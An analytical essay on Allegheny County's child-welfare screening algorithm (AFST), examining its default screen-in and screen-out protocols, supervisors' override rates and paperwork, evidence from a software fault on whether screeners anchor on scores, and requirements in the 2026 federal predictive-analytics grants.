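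*The Devil is in the Details* illustrates the rule with a hypothetical family. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues wrote this 2023 audit of the AFST for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses data on abuses. In their example, someone calls about a five-year-old who scores 5. The child's ten-year-old sibling scores 10, and their fifteen-year-old sibling scores 18. The screener sees a high-risk label for the whole family, which doesn't show that the child in the allegation has a low score.

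Under the current rule, the high-scoring child can be 16 or older if a sibling is under 16. For example, a 17-year-old with a score of 19 and a toddler sibling with a score of 3 meet the requirement.

One sensible reason to use the highest score is that an investigator visits a home, so the agency wants to know whether any child there is in danger. That chance rises with the number of children. If two siblings each have a 20% chance of placement and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one will be placed is 36%. Larger families should therefore reach the cutoff somewhat more often.

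The scale's weakness is that it ranks children, while the county applies it to referrals. The county could instead rank referrals against each other, so that scores of 18 to 20 meant the top 15% of referrals. It would then have to say whether it wants the default to cover 15% of referrals or the present 24%, a question the current scale makes easy to miss.

Applying one score to the whole household also changes who gets flagged. In the ACLU analysis, 33% of households with at least one Black member would have met the high-risk rule, compared with 20% of other households. The number of children in the household did not explain the difference.

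### From one alert to two protocols

When Version 2 replaced the original model around the start of December 2018, the high-risk protocol replaced the mandatory screen-in. Supervisors who overrode the high-risk protocol had to justify the decision in writing. The county also added the low-risk protocol and has since widened it.

| Period | Default to screen in | Default to screen out | What the screener sees |
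|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, from 2016 | A placement score of 18 or more | None | The number, a category and, above the cutoff, an alert |
| Version 2, as of April 2019 | A score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | A score of 10 or less, with every child at least 12 | A label if a protocol applies; otherwise the number |
| April 2024 | A score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | A score of 12 or less, with every child at least 7 | A label if a protocol applies; otherwise the number |

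The 2019 documents are slightly inconsistent about whether a 16-year-old counts for the high-risk rule. In these documents, 24% of referrals fall under the high-risk protocol, 4% under the low-risk protocol and 72% under neither.

The 2024 terms come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, and Gerchick's team had described the same terms a year earlier. The change at the low end matters most to families with children between seven and eleven. If the teacher's eight-year-old had no younger brother and scored 11, the screener would have seen the score and made the decision under the 2019 rules, whereas the software would set the referral to screen out under the 2024 rules. With the two-year-old brother in the home, the low-risk protocol doesn't apply at any score.

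The age threshold of seven matches an earlier rule. Before the tool, Allegheny's staff had to visit before closing a GPS referral involving a child of six or younger, because children of that age suffer most of the fatal and critical maltreatment. The new low-risk rule also treats these children as too vulnerable to have their referrals closed by default.

Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the Version 2 rules on past referrals that staff had investigated. About 24% met the high-risk rule, and in 48% of those at least one child entered placement within two years. (The text of their report gives 43%, and its table 48%.) The 22.3% reported for Version 1 is not directly comparable, because it covered all referrals, including the many that staff had closed. Each version's flagged group had about 2.3 times the placement rate of the average referral in its own sample, so the new flag was about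 as selective as the old one had appeared to be. Among investigated referrals that met the low-risk rule, 7.6% still led to a placement.

Allegheny County DHS said in 2019 that it chose these "nudges" because it was concerned that the score would have too much power over decisions. That reason makes sense only in comparison with a rule that nobody can override, since a default gives a score more power than simply showing it on a screen does. The county also reported that the nudges had done little to bring decisions into line with the model, and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. The wider low-risk protocol is consistent with that approach. The 2024 account explains the changes only in general terms, attributing them to the county's leadership, with input from frontline staff and the county's own data analysis.

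The low-risk screen also hides the number. In 2019, a screener with a low-risk referral saw the words "Low-Risk Protocol, Low-Risk and All Children Age 12+ on Referral" and a recommendation to screen out. The 2024 account describes a notice that the referral is low risk. The county redesigned the screen to reflect the protocols and to remind staff that they were using a new version, but neither reason explains why it removed the number.

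One plausible advantage of showing a high-risk label instead of the exact score is that a supervisor can't dismiss an 18 as only just over the line. But the label also hides a real difference, because children who score 20 have a considerably higher chance of placement than those who score 18. In the Version 2 tests, about 55% of investigated referrals with a child who scored 20 ended in placement. Anyone who knows the rule can still work out that the label means a score of 18, 19 or 20. The exact score is hidden only where a default applies. If a 17-year-old scores 20 and there is no younger child in the home, no default applies, so the screener sees the 20 and staff have full discretion.

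### Who should decide where the line goes?

In the ACLU's analysis, Gerchick and her colleagues use details like these to argue that the tool's developers were setting public policy while appearing to do statistics. They begin with a footnote in the 2017 methodology, where the developers call one of their thresholds for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". A different threshold might have changed whether mental health diagnoses or public benefits counted against a family. They make the same argument about the twenty score groups, the highest-score rule and the protocols. Each has an alternative that would flag different families, and in their view the county adopted them without meaningful democratic oversight.

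To show how much these choices matter, they compared six ways of combining scores and measuring outcomes. One compared each child's score with what happened to that child. Another compared the household's label with whether any child in the household entered placement. The tool often performed best when they measured it by child, as the developers generally did, and sometimes performed worse when they measured it by household, which is how staff use it. This criticism applies less to the Version 2 protocols, because the developers tested those at the referral level.

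HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), which also criticizes the tool, mistakenly lists race among the factors in the score. The county left race out, although other predictors, such as time in jail, are correlated with race.

Gerchick's team asked Allegheny County for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when the paper came out, so the county's position has to come from its other documents. In Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the county agreed with its ethics reviewers that failing to use the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise ethical issues. That supports using the score but doesn't justify any particular cutoff, because the same accurate ranking could be used with a cutoff of 15, 18 or 20.

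The county also held three early meetings with key stakeholders and funders, then three open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the ACLU. It wrote that their feedback influenced the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critical analysis of the language in the county's official documents, describes one discussion in which people asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. The question and answer were fair, but the exchange did not give anyone outside the agency a say in how many families the rule should flag.

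Critics are only partly right that the developers presented policy choices as technical ones. In 2017 the developers described the level of risk that justifies action as "admittedly normative and context-specific", and they wrote openly that the choice of Act 33 events reflected leadership's priorities. In its 2024 account, the county was just as open that leadership drove the later changes. The critics have a stronger case that the methodology reports omit how many extra investigations the county would accept to catch one more serious case. The 2017 report contains most of the numbers needed to put that question to the public. The county could publish the likely results of several cutoffs, choose one and defend the choice.

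## Who can override the default, and how often do they?

In Allegheny, a screener can recommend closing a referral that carries the high-risk alert, but only a supervisor can close it. Screeners began making recommendations when the county introduced the tool, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Until then, they had mainly gathered information for the supervisor. A supervisor reviewing a flagged referral now has both the screener's recommendation and the default to consider, and the two may conflict.

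Suppose the teacher's referral about the hungry eight-year-old scores 19, and the software sets it to "screen in". The screener calls the school and learns that the mother started treatment last month and that the children's grandmother has moved in. Neither fact is in the county's records yet, so the screener recommends closing the referral. The supervisor can keep the default or override it, but because the eight-year-old's brother is two, someone must visit before she overrides it. If the children were nine and eleven, she could override it without a visit.

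The county's field screen rules also require a visit to any family with four or more referrals in two years if the county has investigated none of them. The county used this rule "very rarely". About 10% of general protective services referrals went to the field screening unit, 82% of those because a child was under four and 16% because staff wanted more information.

### What the supervisor has to write

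Version 2 required a written justification for overrides, which the county already documented and reviewed. In their 2019 account of the rule, Vaithianathan and colleagues didn't say what the justification must contain, how long it should be or who reads it. County leaders received monthly quality assurance reports, but the county described these as a way to monitor the tool's performance, which is different from checking a supervisor's reasons for closing a particular referral.

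The effect of requiring reasons for overrides depends on who reads them. A manager who reads them the same day can still send an investigator. An analyst who reads them at the end of the year may notice that supervisors keep closing the same kind of referral, such as truancy complaints about fifteen-year-olds, and suggest changing the rule. If nobody reads them, the requirement only makes overriding slower.

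The earlier documentation doesn't seem to have been very informative. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018), Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, several of whom worked on the tool, wrote that the overrides of the highest-risk cases "have been difficult to explain". One possible explanation they gave was that Allegheny's staff handled calls from a statewide hotline Pennsylvania had set up slightly differently, and the county had not fitted the tool into that process well. Another was that the model had become less accurate in use, in which case some of the overrides were justified. A good written record would have let them check these explanations. The later demand for written justification may have been a response to this problem, though the developers didn't give that as the reason.

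The Version 2 rules list "override documentation required" for the high-risk protocol but list no documentation for the low-risk protocol, although staff can override both defaults. Under the published rules, then, a supervisor has to explain in writing why she is closing a high-risk referral but not why she is investigating a low-risk one.

### Deciding alone, with a sign-off or in a team

Allegheny's supervisor sign-off is one of several ways to assign the decision. An agency could instead let the screener decide alone, with no default to override, and Oregon's procedure came close to this. This is the quickest arrangement because it takes nobody else's time, but it makes one front-line worker answerable for the outcome, and nobody else looks at the referral before it closes. If the agency added a default, a nervous screener would have good reason not to override it.

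A supervisor's sign-off adds a consultation and, in Allegheny, a written justification. The county's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes per referral doesn't separate out the supervisor's time. If about 2,500 referrals a year carry the alert and supervisors override 39% of them, the highest rate the county's figures imply, they write nearly 1,000 justifications a year, or about four each working day. At ten minutes each, the writing takes the whole office roughly 160 hours a year.

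Investigating those 1,000 families would take far more staff time than writing the overrides. But the supervisor has to write the override herself, while an unnecessary investigation takes up an investigator's time and the family's. Even a short form can therefore discourage overrides that would save the agency work. The county counted more than 80 intake decisions a day in 2024, so ten minutes matters to the person filling in the form.

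A supervisor who signs off on closing a referral takes more of the blame if the screener recommended investigating, because she has gone against both the screener and the software. If the screener also recommended closing it, the file shows that two people agreed.

Teams use the most staff time. A five-member Colorado team that spends five to ten minutes on a referral uses 25 to 50 minutes of staff time. The four-person teams that Haim and Vaithianathan studied use at least an hour per referral. This is in addition to the time spent taking the call. With a team, though, a worker rarely has to close a high-scoring referral alone.

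A team also has to give its reasons aloud, and a note-taker can record them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When the workers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm lacked context and put too much weight on history and particular risk factors. They were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score. Their objections are sensible in general, but would apply to almost any score. A reviewer learns much less from a recorded reason like "the score relies on old history" than from one like "all five earlier referrals came from the father during a custody case".

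### How often supervisors override

The published rates for Allegheny look inconsistent, partly because they count different things.

| Period | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First year, from August 2016 | Mandatory screen-ins that supervisors overrode | Nearly 1 in 4 |
| First year, from August 2016 | Children in the highest risk category whom the county screened out | More than 30% |
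| August 2016 to August 2017 | Referrals with a mandatory screen-in score that staff screened in | 63% |
| 1 December 2016 to 29 November 2018 | Referrals flagged for screen-in where the decision followed the default | 61% |
| As of April 2024 | Overrides of the high-risk and low-risk protocols | "Regularly", with no rate |

The lowest estimate comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who examined 11,157 referrals screened since the launch. The two first-year figures listed below it come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in 2018. The 61% is the concurrence rate in the department's evaluation summary.

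If staff screened in 63% of flagged referrals, they may still have overridden fewer than 37%, because Chouldechova and colleagues sorted outcomes into four groups: "screen in", "screen out", "already active" (presumably meaning that the family had an open case) and "unknown/pending". If the last two groups made up about 12% of flagged referrals, then 63% screened in and 25% screened out would both be correct.

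The county's figure for children makes this explanation less plausible. If the county screened out more than 30% of the highest-risk children, that leaves at most 7% for the other groups, assuming the rates for children and referrals are similar. They may differ, since a referral can include several children. The safest estimate is that supervisors overrode the alert in between a quarter and two-fifths of cases under Version 1.

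The 63% and 61% figures are more comparable, and their periods overlap by about nine months. They don't suggest that supervisors followed the alert more often as they got used to it. The second period ended just as Version 2 arrived, so the 61% can't show whether the written justification reduced overrides. In its 2024 account, Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote only that supervisors override the defaults "regularly". To find out whether the written justification discourages overrides, the county would need the same rate for the years after 2018, separately for each protocol.

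Chouldechova and colleagues also found that the override rate varied from one supervisor to the next. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that senior screeners screened in a higher share of referrals than their junior colleagues. So whether a flagged family gets a visit depends partly on who is on shift. The tool was supposed to reduce this kind of variation, but the county's evaluation found no evidence that it made screening more consistent. That part of the evaluation covered only 11 screeners and could have detected only a very large change.

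### Why "mandatory" was the wrong word

The county's figures for the first year cover the other score categories too. The last column repeats the historical rates for comparison.

| Category | Screened in, August 2016 to August 2017 | Screened in, historical data |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 63% | 75% |
| High | 49% | 49% |
| Medium | 43% | 36% |
| Low | 30% | 24% |
| No score | 25% | – |

"Default" describes the screen-in rule more accurately than "mandatory" or "auto screen-in". The rule was mandatory for screeners, who could not close a flagged referral, but more than a third of flagged referrals were not screened in. The county put "mandatory" in quotation marks in 2018 and explained why in a footnote. Its evaluation summary a year later used "auto screen-in", which is no better and also needed a footnote.

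In the historical column, staff screened in 75% of such referrals when there was no alert, compared with 63% once there was one. That drop seems to count against the idea that the alert forced investigations, but the before-and-after comparison is poor because other things were changing too. Changes to Pennsylvania's child protection law took effect at the end of 2014, referrals increased, and the share that staff screened in was already falling when the tool was introduced. In its 2024 review of the research, the county cites a comparison of screening before and after the launch in which the chance of investigation rose for the highest-risk referrals and fell for the lowest-risk ones.

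The alert itself also seems to have pushed some referrals towards investigation, while leaving supervisors free to close many others. Chouldechova and colleagues found that screen-outs dropped sharply at a score of 18, where the alert began. If supervisors had considered only the family's risk, the rate should have fallen more gradually from 17 to 18.

Even so, the workers' judgment influenced decisions more than the score did. Chouldechova and colleagues multiplied the screeners' initial risk and safety ratings, each on a scale of 1 to 3, and found that the product matched the final decisions much more closely than the score did. The ratings showed no clear association with the score, so the two often conflicted when the supervisor had to choose.

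### Full discretion on paper, pressure at the desk

In 2018, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services addressed whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score". It answered that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions, regardless of generated AFST scores". As evidence, it noted that 63% of mandatory screen-ins went to investigation and that roughly 30% of calls with even the lowest scores were screened in.

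That is good evidence against the claim that the tool makes the decisions, but weaker evidence about fear. A supervisor might close 37% of flagged referrals and still leave the default in place on others that she would have closed without the alert, and the override rate doesn't count those cases.

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed staff at the hotline and used contextual inquiry, which involves watching people do their ordinary work and asking them about it. They found that screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what had caused the family's situation, and then used that account to judge whether the score made sense.

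Some screeners told interviewers that they felt pressured to follow the tool's recommendations. Some were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, and some felt that the agency discounted their feedback about the tool. The county repeated these findings in its 2024 review of the research, so they are hard to dismiss as hostile outside criticism. Because the findings come from interviews, they establish that some staff felt pressure, but not how many decisions it changed.

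The county's statement about discretion and the workers' statements about pressure can both be true. The county was describing the authority to decide, which belongs to the supervisor. Most of the workers who described pressure were screeners, who have no authority to override. A screener who expects an argument may recommend investigation even though she would prefer to close the referral. The supervisor then sees a recommendation that agrees with the alert and has less reason to question either. The file records agreement, so the screener's disagreement never shows up in the override rate.

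The county's percentages also come from an earlier period, 2016 and 2017, when the original alert was in use. By the time Kawakami and colleagues published their findings, supervisors had needed a written justification for more than three years.

Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners also didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, despite the county's training. One screener asked a researcher to explain it. Others reran the tool with slightly different information to see how the score changed. This is a reasonable way to learn about a poorly explained system, but it can mislead. If a screener removes an uncle from the referral and the score falls from 18 to 14, she may conclude that any uncle increases the risk, when the cause was this uncle's jail record.

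Screeners could also re-run the tool instead of overriding it. They can't change a score by hand, but they enter the people on the referral, and the highest-scoring child determines whether the default applies. If a screener leaves out a teenage cousin who only sometimes sleeps at the house, the alert may disappear, along with the need for written reasons. The county described the re-runs as attempts to understand the tool, and there is no evidence that staff used them to avoid overrides. Still, the harder an agency makes it to override a default, the more tempting this becomes, and the agency would see only a falling override rate.

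In a February 2017 survey, part of an evaluation the county commissioned from the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates, only half of the screeners were confident in the tool's ability to assess risk. Nearly three-quarters occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% frequently did. (The percentages fit a survey of about 18 people, so one person's answer could change them noticeably.) The county then planned a function that would let workers report surprising scores to the research team, who would review every report anonymously. The plan was sensible, but workers will keep using such a function only if they hear what happened to their reports, and the screeners Kawakami and colleagues met did not seem to think theirs had made a difference.

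### Is the blame lopsided?

Suppose a supervisor overrides the alert and closes a referral, and the child is badly hurt a month later. The file will contain the high-risk warning and her signed reasons for going against it. If she leaves the default in place and the visit turns up nothing, the file will show that she followed the warning. The family may have had a frightening few weeks, but she is unlikely to be asked to explain her decision.

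The default makes an existing imbalance worse. As Haim and Vaithianathan pointed out, hotline staff had reason to fear missing a child even before anyone scored referrals. The alert adds a record that the agency's own software had flagged the family. Requiring a written justification for an override adds to the imbalance again, because the supervisor must record an argument that may later look foolish before anyone knows the outcome.

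The outcome a supervisor fears, a child's death or near-fatal injury, is rare. If supervisors override 1,000 alerts a year and choose no better than chance, about two of those families would be linked to a death or near-fatal injury, including any that had already happened. The number would be lower if they choose well. Those cases could still end a supervisor's career, and the several hundred families spared an unnecessary visit would never know about it.

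But supervisors overrode the alert at least a quarter of the time, which they would rarely do if fear of blame dominated these decisions. The overall screen-in rate also rose only from 41.7% to 42.2% in the tool's first year. And staff went against the highest scores at least about as often as the lowest. They did not screen in 37% of the mandatory group, and they investigated 30% of the low group, where caution should have led them to investigate more. These figures don't rule out defensive decisions, but they suggest that blame is one influence among several, at least under Version 1.

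Version 2 offers a better test of defensive screening, because it has one default for high-risk referrals and another for low-risk ones. Fear of blame would be expected to make supervisors keep the high-risk default and override the low-risk one, and the paperwork encourages the same pattern. If the county published both override rates, adjusted for how often staff used to investigate each group, a large gap would be evidence of defensive screening. It would not show which overrides were right, since some low-scoring referrals do need a visit.

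An agency can reduce the imbalance by asking supervisors to explain overrides in both directions. A supervisor who investigates a low-risk family against the default would write a sentence explaining why, just as she does when she closes a high-risk referral. The agency could also judge an override by what the supervisor knew when she made it. Otherwise, the staff with the best reasons to disagree with the default will learn not to override it.

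### What the 2026 federal grants require

More agencies will face these choices as they test predictive models with federal money. Through *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, offered $6 million for three-year pilot projects. Only state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies could apply, and they could propose uses including hotline screening, flagging high-risk investigations and finding foster homes.

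The funding notice calls professional judgment critical but "prone to error when used on its own", especially where staff turnover and caseloads are high. Every grantee must monitor its model and, as part of this, explain how it will set and evaluate its risk thresholds and whether they suit the jurisdiction, "including opportunities for clinical overrides".

The requirement doesn't specify whether a screener, a supervisor or a team can override the default. It also doesn't require written reasons for overrides, reporting of the override rate, or protection for staff who disagree with the model. Reviewers scored applications partly on how well they combined predictive analytics with professional judgment and oversight, and on how they would evaluate thresholds, but the scoring criteria for thresholds omit overrides. An agency could apparently satisfy the notice with a button that any screener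 can press, which would hardly constrain staff, or with a form that needs the director's signature, which would come close to making the model's decision final.

The Children's Bureau, which runs the programme, must review and approve the planning stages before a grantee begins implementation, and it will hold monthly meetings with the whole group. It could use the review or the meetings to ask each agency who may override a threshold and how the agency will count overrides.

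The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) awarded roughly $600,000 each to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation to test predictive analytics in child welfare, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. The pilots were due to begin on 30 September 2026, and some of the projects will use models to help triage hotline calls. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that all of them focus on "decision support, not decision making".

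That description would fit both Colorado and Allegheny, although only Allegheny's supervisors have to override a default and put their reasons on file.

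## Do screeners anchor on the score?

When a supervisor keeps a default, the file doesn't show whether she agreed with the score or was swayed by it. A wrong score makes it possible to distinguish the two, provided she still has access to the correct information. Allegheny accidentally showed hotline staff false scores about real children, which no agency could ethically do as an experiment.

### A software fault put wrong scores on the screen

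After the AFST launched in August 2016, some of the database queries that fed it returned zeros instead of the real counts. Suppose the father of the teacher's hungry eight-year-old had been in jail twice. The screener could open his jail records, but the model might receive a zero for them and produce a score of 9 instead of 16. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to 1 February 2019 and write that screeners did not know about the fault. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes it as a problem in the tool's first year, which seems too short given that repair date.

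Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated each score from corrected data and compared this *assessed* score with the *shown* score that had appeared on the screen. Most pairs were equal or very close. When they differed, the shown score was usually too low.

The data covered January 2015 to December 2017, about a year and a half on either side of the launch. The researchers kept only referrals that had a score and for which staff could choose whether to investigate. They dropped the 19% that the law required the county to investigate, then 19% of the remainder because the family was already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals.

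Among families with similar shown scores, the chance of an investigation still varied with the assessed score, so staff were not simply following the score on the screen.

| On the screen | What should have appeared | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| The mandatory screen-in alert | Alert or no alert | 66% |
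| The mandatory screen-in alert | No alert | 57% |

The same thing happened at the bottom of the scale, where staff screened in around 30% of referrals with the lowest shown scores but very few of those with the lowest assessed scores. The county had cited a similar 30% as evidence that staff felt free to go against the tool. Staff did feel free to do so, but many of the low scores they went against were probably wrong.

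When a family should have triggered the alert, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even if the placement score displayed was more than 12 points too low.

### Why partial anchoring could remain

These results are strong evidence against blind compliance. A weaker pull from the number is harder to exclude, and a simple equation shows why:

chance of screening in = a + b × (what the call and records indicate) + c × (shown score)

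a is a starting level, and b and c are the weights that staff give to their own information and to the score. If staff followed the score blindly, b would be zero, and the table shows that it isn't. Anchoring means that c is above zero, which is quite possible even when b is large.

As the table shows, staff investigated 57% of the families who triggered an alert in error, which suggests some anchoring. In the county's first-year figures, staff screened in 49% of referrals in the "high" category, just below the cutoff. If the wrongly flagged families resembled that category, the alert raised their chance of an investigation by about eight percentage points. This is a rough estimate because the two samples differ.

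Scores that were too high but did not trigger the alert also seem to have had some effect. Staff investigated these families about as often as families correctly given the same score, even though their assessed risk was lower. Cheng and Chouldechova examined 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, adjusting for the allegations, the family's characteristics, the month and the supervisor. Compared with referrals correctly given the same score, those whose score was too low were 12 percentage points more likely to be screened in, while those whose score was too high were only about 4 percentage points less likely.

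They suggest that staff may find inflated scores harder to detect, or may care more about missing a child than about making a needless visit. Possibly, the inflated scores were only slightly too high and needed little correction. Their regression would not show this, because it records the direction of each error but not its size.

The evidence conflicts on whether the alert itself changed screeners' decisions. Among referrals that qualified for an alert, the screen-in rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. This comparison is better than the county's older historical figures, which suggested the opposite, because it uses the months just before the launch and excludes referrals on which staff had no choice. But staff investigated families who qualified for the alert and didn't get it as often as those who did. If the alert had caused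 the rise, the rate for families who didn't get it should have stayed near 58%.

Other changes at the launch may explain part of this. Screeners began rating risk and safety and making recommendations, and the case management system began importing families' service records automatically. Any of these changes could have drawn screeners' attention to families with long histories, with or without an alert.

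The comparison may also be flawed. Some scores changed on recalculation because the information about a family had changed since the call, for example because the county now identified a different adult as the perpetrator. An investigation can reveal such changes, so some assessed scores may be high partly because staff screened the referral in, which would make their decisions look better than they were. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* treats these later changes as less likely than the database fault to alter a score much. A comparison limited to referrals that only the database fault affected would show whether the later changes influenced the result.

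### Staff could read what the model had missed

A screener could make a good decision without noticing that a score was wrong. She could read about the father's two spells in jail, judge the referral on that basis and pay little attention to the score of 9. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access to the original records a key reason for their result. They also point out that the screeners had time to inspect the records and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed.

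Screeners with access to the data warehouse don't always check it. In interviews just before the launch, some said they checked it for nearly every report, and others for fewer than half. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) puts a typical search at 10 to 15 minutes, though a family with a long history could take an hour or more. Screeners under pressure could save a lot of time by using the score instead of searching, but they would then lose the means of catching a score that was wrongly low.

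The Colorado county's workers could make a similar check. Grimon and Mills report that most of their model's predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection, which a team member looks up anyway. But the team has much less time per referral, so it might only briefly mention a long history that the model missed.

An explanation beside the score could expose errors or discourage screeners from checking the records. If the AFST had displayed its inputs, a screener might have seen "jail: 0" next to the name of a man she knew had been in jail, and someone might have found the fault. Or she might have trusted the display and never opened the jail records. One screener asked the county to add the family's child protection history to the automatic summary. That would be convenient, but a summary drawn from the faulty queries would have repeated the model's mistake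 more persuasively.

Screeners protect a family when they work around a bad score, but catching individual errors didn't lead anyone to the fault quickly. In the evaluators' follow-up survey in early 2017, nine of the 18 screeners said they told a supervisor when a score looked inaccurate, and one contacted the technology staff. The county had corrected a separate problem with duplicate identity numbers in November 2016, but the false zeros continued for about two more years.

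This safeguard would miss some errors. If the county's records attach a stranger's arrest to the father, the screener and the model both use the same false record. During the fault, staff still had information that the model had lost, so their decisions show whether they could do better than the model in that situation, but not what they do when they and the model share a mistake.

### Staff who had never worked without a score

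The screeners' earlier experience raised an obvious worry about their successors. People who learned the job with a score on the screen might never learn to judge a referral without one. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for this in 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided 76 screeners into three groups:

- 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it
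- 16 junior screeners, who started after the launch and handled at least 300
- 49 temporary screeners, a category for everyone else, who together handled a quarter of the referrals

The average shown score was 13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for the other two groups, so their caseloads were similar by this measure. However, supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave the more complex cases to experienced staff.

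Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior or temporary screeners did. Among otherwise similar referrals, each extra point was associated with a rise in the chance of screening in of 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners, 1.1 for junior screeners and 0.7 for temporary ones. From a score of 1 to a score of 20, the chance rises by about 15 percentage points for a senior screener and 21 for a junior one. But two similar referrals are more likely to differ by two to five points, which means a difference of 1.6 to 4 percentage points for a senior screener. Junior screeners screened in fewer referrals overall, so their stronger response to the score brought them closer to senior screeners at high scores.

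These figures probably overstate the score's influence on screeners. The model uses jail and behavioural health records that the researchers' adjustments leave out, so a screener who read those records and ignored the score would still seem to follow it. Among referrals about Black and white children, each additional point on the score was associated with a 0.6-point rise in the screen-in rate during the fault and a 1.9-point rise after the repair. Staff may have trusted the repaired score more, but a correct score also matches more closely what they read for themselves, and Version 2 had introduced new defaults by then.

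The wrong scores give a more useful comparison. Senior screeners were 14 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral when its below-cutoff score was too low than when the same score was correct. The difference was 15 points for junior screeners and 14 for temporary screeners. So people who had never screened referrals in Allegheny without a score made up for its errors about as well as senior screeners did.

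This should reduce the worry about anchoring but not end it. With 27 regular screeners, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. The junior staff also worked alongside people who had done the job before the score was introduced. A hotline where everyone learned the job with a score on the screen might do worse, but the researchers couldn't test this because the fault was gone before Allegheny became such a hotline.

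### What screeners said they did with the score

The Hornby Zeller evaluators surveyed 16 of the county's 21 screeners about two months after the launch and 18 in the follow-up. In each survey, seven people said they used the score for all or most of their recommendations, apart from mandatory referrals, and five said they rarely or never used it.

Three of the screeners who didn't use the score in the follow-up said they had already formed a recommendation before running the tool. Many screeners liked the score because it helped validate their decisions. Judging first protects a screener from the usual form of anchoring, but she may become overconfident when the score matches her judgment.

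The first survey also asked about the thermometer, a coloured graphic that displayed the score. Six of the 16 screeners had no opinion, and seven of the other ten found it somewhat or very helpful. (The evaluation's executive summary reverses this, stating that 70% of those with an opinion found it of little or no help.) Some wanted the number displayed larger or the colours improved, and one thought a number alone would be enough. A display that is easy to read may influence screeners more, but asking whether they find it helpful can't show whether it does.

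When a score was high, 11 of the 18 screeners in the follow-up (61%) rarely or never went back to search the data warehouse more thoroughly. The same number rarely or never searched further in the case management system. Most of those who explained why said they had already done the searches, so these figures are not necessarily evidence of automation bias. One gave a more worrying reason, that "the score stands for what is pulled" by the tool. This screener was treating the score as a substitute for the records, which was unsafe at the time because of the fault.

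The evaluators asked about high scores, although searching the records matters more when a low score may have missed something. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study in which radiologists handled an AI system's false alarms fairly well, but a "clean" result could suppress their own search for cancer. Allegheny's screeners did nearly the reverse, correcting low scores more than high ones. A plausible reason is that many of them had searched the records before they saw the score, so a low score came too late to discourage the search.

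One screener's complaint in the survey suggests that the software enforced part of this order by locking the boxes for the risk and safety ratings once the score appeared. The screener wanted the boxes to stay open so that staff could adjust the ratings. Locking them keeps the score from changing the ratings, which strengthens the earlier finding by Chouldechova and colleagues that final decisions matched these ratings more closely than they matched the score.

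### Does it help to judge first?

Experiments can vary whether people make a judgment before or after seeing advice, which isn't possible with the Allegheny data. In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 members of the public in Spain judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Each participant read witness testimony in three criminal cases. The system's assessment agreed with the testimony in the first two and contradicted it in the third. One group had to confirm or change the system's assessment before giving their own judgment, while the other gave their own judgment first.

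Wrong advice made people less accurate, especially when they saw it before giving their own judgment. Both groups had already read the testimony, so judging first helped because it made people commit to a view. Allegheny's rating boxes require screeners to do the same.

The size of the effect may not carry over to screeners. The participants were not professionals, had no supervisor and would never learn that a defendant had hurt someone. The group that saw the advice first also had to accept or change it before giving their own judgment, which is closer to Allegheny's preselected decision than to a displayed score. The experiment imitated RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials there disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, while Allegheny's supervisors overrode their alert at least a quarter of the time. The jobs differ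 in many ways, but the Catalan officials never record their own judgment before they see the system's.

In medicine, judging first has shown less benefit. Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own answers first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The three-point gap was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

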